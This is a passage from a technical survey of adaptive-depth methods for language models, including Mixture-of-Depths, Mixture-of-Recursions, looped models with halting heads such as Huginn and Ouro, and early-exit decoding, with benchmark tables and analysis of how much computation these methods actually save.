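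### Mixture-of-Depths

Another option is to build variable depth into a model from the start of training. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, fix the amount of computation in advance and let the model learn which tokens receive it. A small router gives each token a score at certain layers:

score = w · x

where x is the token's vector and w is a learned vector. Only the k tokens with the highest scores go through the layer. The others keep their vectors unchanged and move on to the next layer, so a token can skip a layer in the middle and still use later ones, which early exit doesn't allow.

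In the best version, every other layer processed only 256 of the 2,048 tokens in a text, or 12.5%, so an average token went through about 56% of the layers. Because the number of tokens each layer processes is fixed, the amount of computation is known in advance, and no batch has to wait for an unexpectedly slow token.

Raposo and colleagues compared models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained with the same amount of computation. The best Mixture-of-Depths models improved on ordinary transformers by up to 1.5% on the training objective. A 220-million-parameter version slightly outperformed the best ordinary model, which was the same size, and its training steps ran more than 60% faster. The routing had to be learned, because selecting tokens at random gave much worse results.

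Choosing the top 256 tokens is a problem when the model generates text, because a token's rank depends on tokens that don't exist yet. Raposo and colleagues trained a small predictor to estimate from the token alone whether it would be in the top 256. The predictor was right at least 97% of the time, and using it hardly affected the results.

Preliminary results suggest that tokens tend to go through more layers when the model is uncertain about the next token. But the router can't rely on difficulty alone, because later tokens can't attend to a token at any layer it skips. The router also has to learn which tokens will be useful later.

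### Mixture-of-Recursions

Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Recursions*, combine routing with repeated layers. In their models, the first and last layers run once, and the layers between them form a block that runs up to two, three or four times. They tested two routing rules. In expert-choice routing, a router picks the highest-scoring tokens before each pass, choosing only from tokens that went through the previous pass. With three passes, all tokens go through the first, two-thirds the second and one-third the third. In token-choice routing, the router sets each token's number of passes at the start.

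The table compares models trained with the same amount of computation. The adaptive models use expert-choice routing, and accuracy is the average over six tests.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 315 million | 20 billion | 2.782 | 42.3% |
| Two passes for every token | 167 million | 20 billion | 2.808 | 42.6% |
| Up to two passes | 167 million | 27 billion | 2.751 | 43.1% |
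| Three passes for every token | 118 million | 20 billion | 2.847 | 41.5% |
| Up to three passes | 118 million | 30 billion | 2.793 | 42.6% |

The adaptive models trained on more text because each token needed less computation, which explains part of their advantage but not all of it. When the model with up to two passes trained on only 20 billion tokens, its loss was 2.775, still lower than the ordinary transformer's, with 25% less computation. Token-choice routing did much worse, with a loss of 2.916 for up to three passes. At the smallest size tested, 135 million parameters, the adaptive model also did worse than an ordinary transformer.

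Repeated layers help with batching too. Every pass uses the same weights, so a server can replace a finished token with one from another text, even if the two are on different passes. This and a smaller cache, which leaves room for larger batches, raised throughput by up to 2.06 times in models based on a 360-million-parameter design, though their predictions were slightly worse.

How much computation this saves depends on the software as well as the model. *T-LoopFormer* (2026), which also sets each token's number of passes at the start, notes that a simple implementation still runs the block on the whole text in every pass and so saves no computation.

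### Looped models that decide when to stop

Looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, run one block of layers many times, and the number of passes can change after training. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, the 3.5-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier. Huginn has two opening layers, a repeated block of four layers and two closing layers. During training, the number of passes varied at random around an average of 32. With 32 passes, an input goes through 132 layers in total.

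Huginn can stop when the KL divergence between the predictions from two successive passes becomes small. This needs no extra training, but it compares each prediction with the previous one instead of the final one, so the model could stop too soon if its prediction pauses before changing again. More passes improved Huginn's results, and its scores levelled off sooner on easier question sets than on GSM8K's maths problems. This shows that some tasks benefit more from extra passes, but not that adaptive stopping beats a fixed number of passes with the same compute.

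#### Trained halting heads

Other looped models have a halting head, a small extra layer that gives the probability of stopping after each pass. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, 2026) shows why the average number of passes calculated from these probabilities can be lower than the number the model actually makes. Suppose a model can make up to four passes, and the head gives a 50% chance of stopping after each of the first three. The probabilities of stopping after passes 1 to 4 are then 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%, for an average of 1.9 passes. But the standard rule stops the model only when the running total reaches 90%. The total after three passes is 87.5%, so the model makes all four.

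Wu and colleagues found this pattern in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters that they trained from scratch. With one common training method, the heads predicted an average of fewer than four passes out of eight, but tokens went through 7.6 to 7.9. That method trains the model on a weighted mixture of the vectors from all the passes, so the model never learns to predict from the single vector available after an early stop.

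Training on the prediction after every pass solved this, but only with a strong penalty that favoured early stops. A 370-million-parameter model then averaged 2.8 passes per token. Compared at 2.8 passes, its loss was 0.022 bits per byte lower than that of a model without a halting head. In batches of 32, however, the slowest token needed 4.4 passes on average, and compared at 4.4 passes the advantage shrank to 0.001 bits per byte. The batch ran 1.6 times as fast as with all eight passes, but would have run 2.3 times as fast if every token had stopped at the average depth.

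Generating one text at a time avoids the wait, but the problem of missing keys and values returns. When the model with a halting head left them out, it did worse than the model without one. When it reused the stopped token's own keys and values instead, it kept almost all of its advantage. The same shortcut failed in CALM, perhaps because CALM's layers have different weights, whereas a looped block uses the same weights on every pass.

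Even under these favourable conditions, the adaptive model didn't beat one trained to make about three passes for every token. At 140 million parameters, a model trained for three passes was only about 0.02 bits per byte worse than one trained for eight. Because the five extra passes add so little on average, choosing which tokens receive them can't improve predictions much either.

#### Ouro

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced Ouro, a family of openly released looped models with a trained exit gate. Without a correction, such a gate tends to learn to exit at the last pass, because late passes get more weight in training and so improve faster, which gives them still more weight. Ouro's training therefore rewards the gate for spreading its probabilities over the passes. According to *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026), a second training stage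 freezes the rest of the model and trains the gate on how much another pass would reduce the loss.

Later tests found that this design adapts to difficulty less than intended. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) reports that most tokens exit after pass 2 or 3, depending on the threshold, and at similar depths to their neighbours. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) cites work in which simple signals, such as confidence or the change between passes, often matched or beat the trained gate.

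Wu and colleagues also tested the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro. At a threshold that preserved its quality, individual tokens skipped about 10% of the passes, but a batch of 32 skipped only about 1%. Variable depth can also complicate further training. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* notes that Ouro's developers had limited success with reinforcement learning, partly because fast text-generation software such as vLLM is built for a fixed depth.

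### Early exit in ordinary models

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested models not trained for early exit. They applied the unembedding at each layer and stopped when the scores were similar enough to the final ones. A real exit rule could not do this because it would not have the final scores. The table shows the largest share of layers each model could skip while losing no more than about five points of accuracy.

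| Model | Layers skipped on MMLU | Layers skipped on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that newer models leave less room for early exit. The drop from Llama 2 to Llama 3 fits this, but gpt-oss-20B, one of the newest models tested, could skip the most. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, although when they compared two Qwen3 models, they found the mixture-of-experts one less suitable for early exit than the standard transformer. Each test used only 100 prompts, so the small differences in the table mean little.

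Longer training is a plausible cause of the drop between the Llama generations. Elhoushi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on different amounts of text and found that more text made the final layer better at prediction but the middle layer much worse. The middle layer of Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of about 110,000 on Wikipedia, compared with 1,900 for Llama 2 7B. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found that the middle layers of Pythia 12B became less like the final layer as training went on.

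Llama 3 was also harder to adapt. LayerSkip training lowered its middle-layer perplexity to 12.2, but accuracy at the last layer fell from 66.5% to 60.5% on MMLU and from 54.2% to 45.0% on GSM8K. Elhoushi and colleagues suggest using LayerSkip from the start of training instead.

#### What exits reveal about redundancy

The tiny savings in the table may underestimate how many layers ordinary models could skip per token. The test reads middle layers the same way as the logit lens, which misses predictions that a trained lens can recover. It also requires the scores as a whole to be similar, but if a model always outputs its most likely token, only the top prediction has to match. By that looser standard, a perfect exit rule could have skipped about a quarter of the layers in the Llama 1 example.

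Results from specially trained models are hard to apply to ordinary ones. LayerSkip trains a model to rely less on its late layers, so good early predictions may come from work that the training moved to earlier layers. Mixture-of-Depths and looped models are trained with variable depth from the start. Their results show that a transformer can predict text well without using the same amount of computation for every token, but an ordinary transformer may still depend on all of its layers.

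Draft & Verify gives more direct evidence because it doesn't change the model's weights. It drafts tokens by skipping some of the middle layers, then checks them with the full model. In the comparison by Elhoushi and colleagues, it made Llama 2 13B about 1.5 times as fast on two summarization tasks. The shortened model must therefore have chosen the same token as the full model quite often, even though nobody had trained it to work without those layers. This supports the pruning results, in which middle layers could often be removed as long as the last ones still ran. But the shortened model also made mistakes, and the method had to run the skipped layers to find them.
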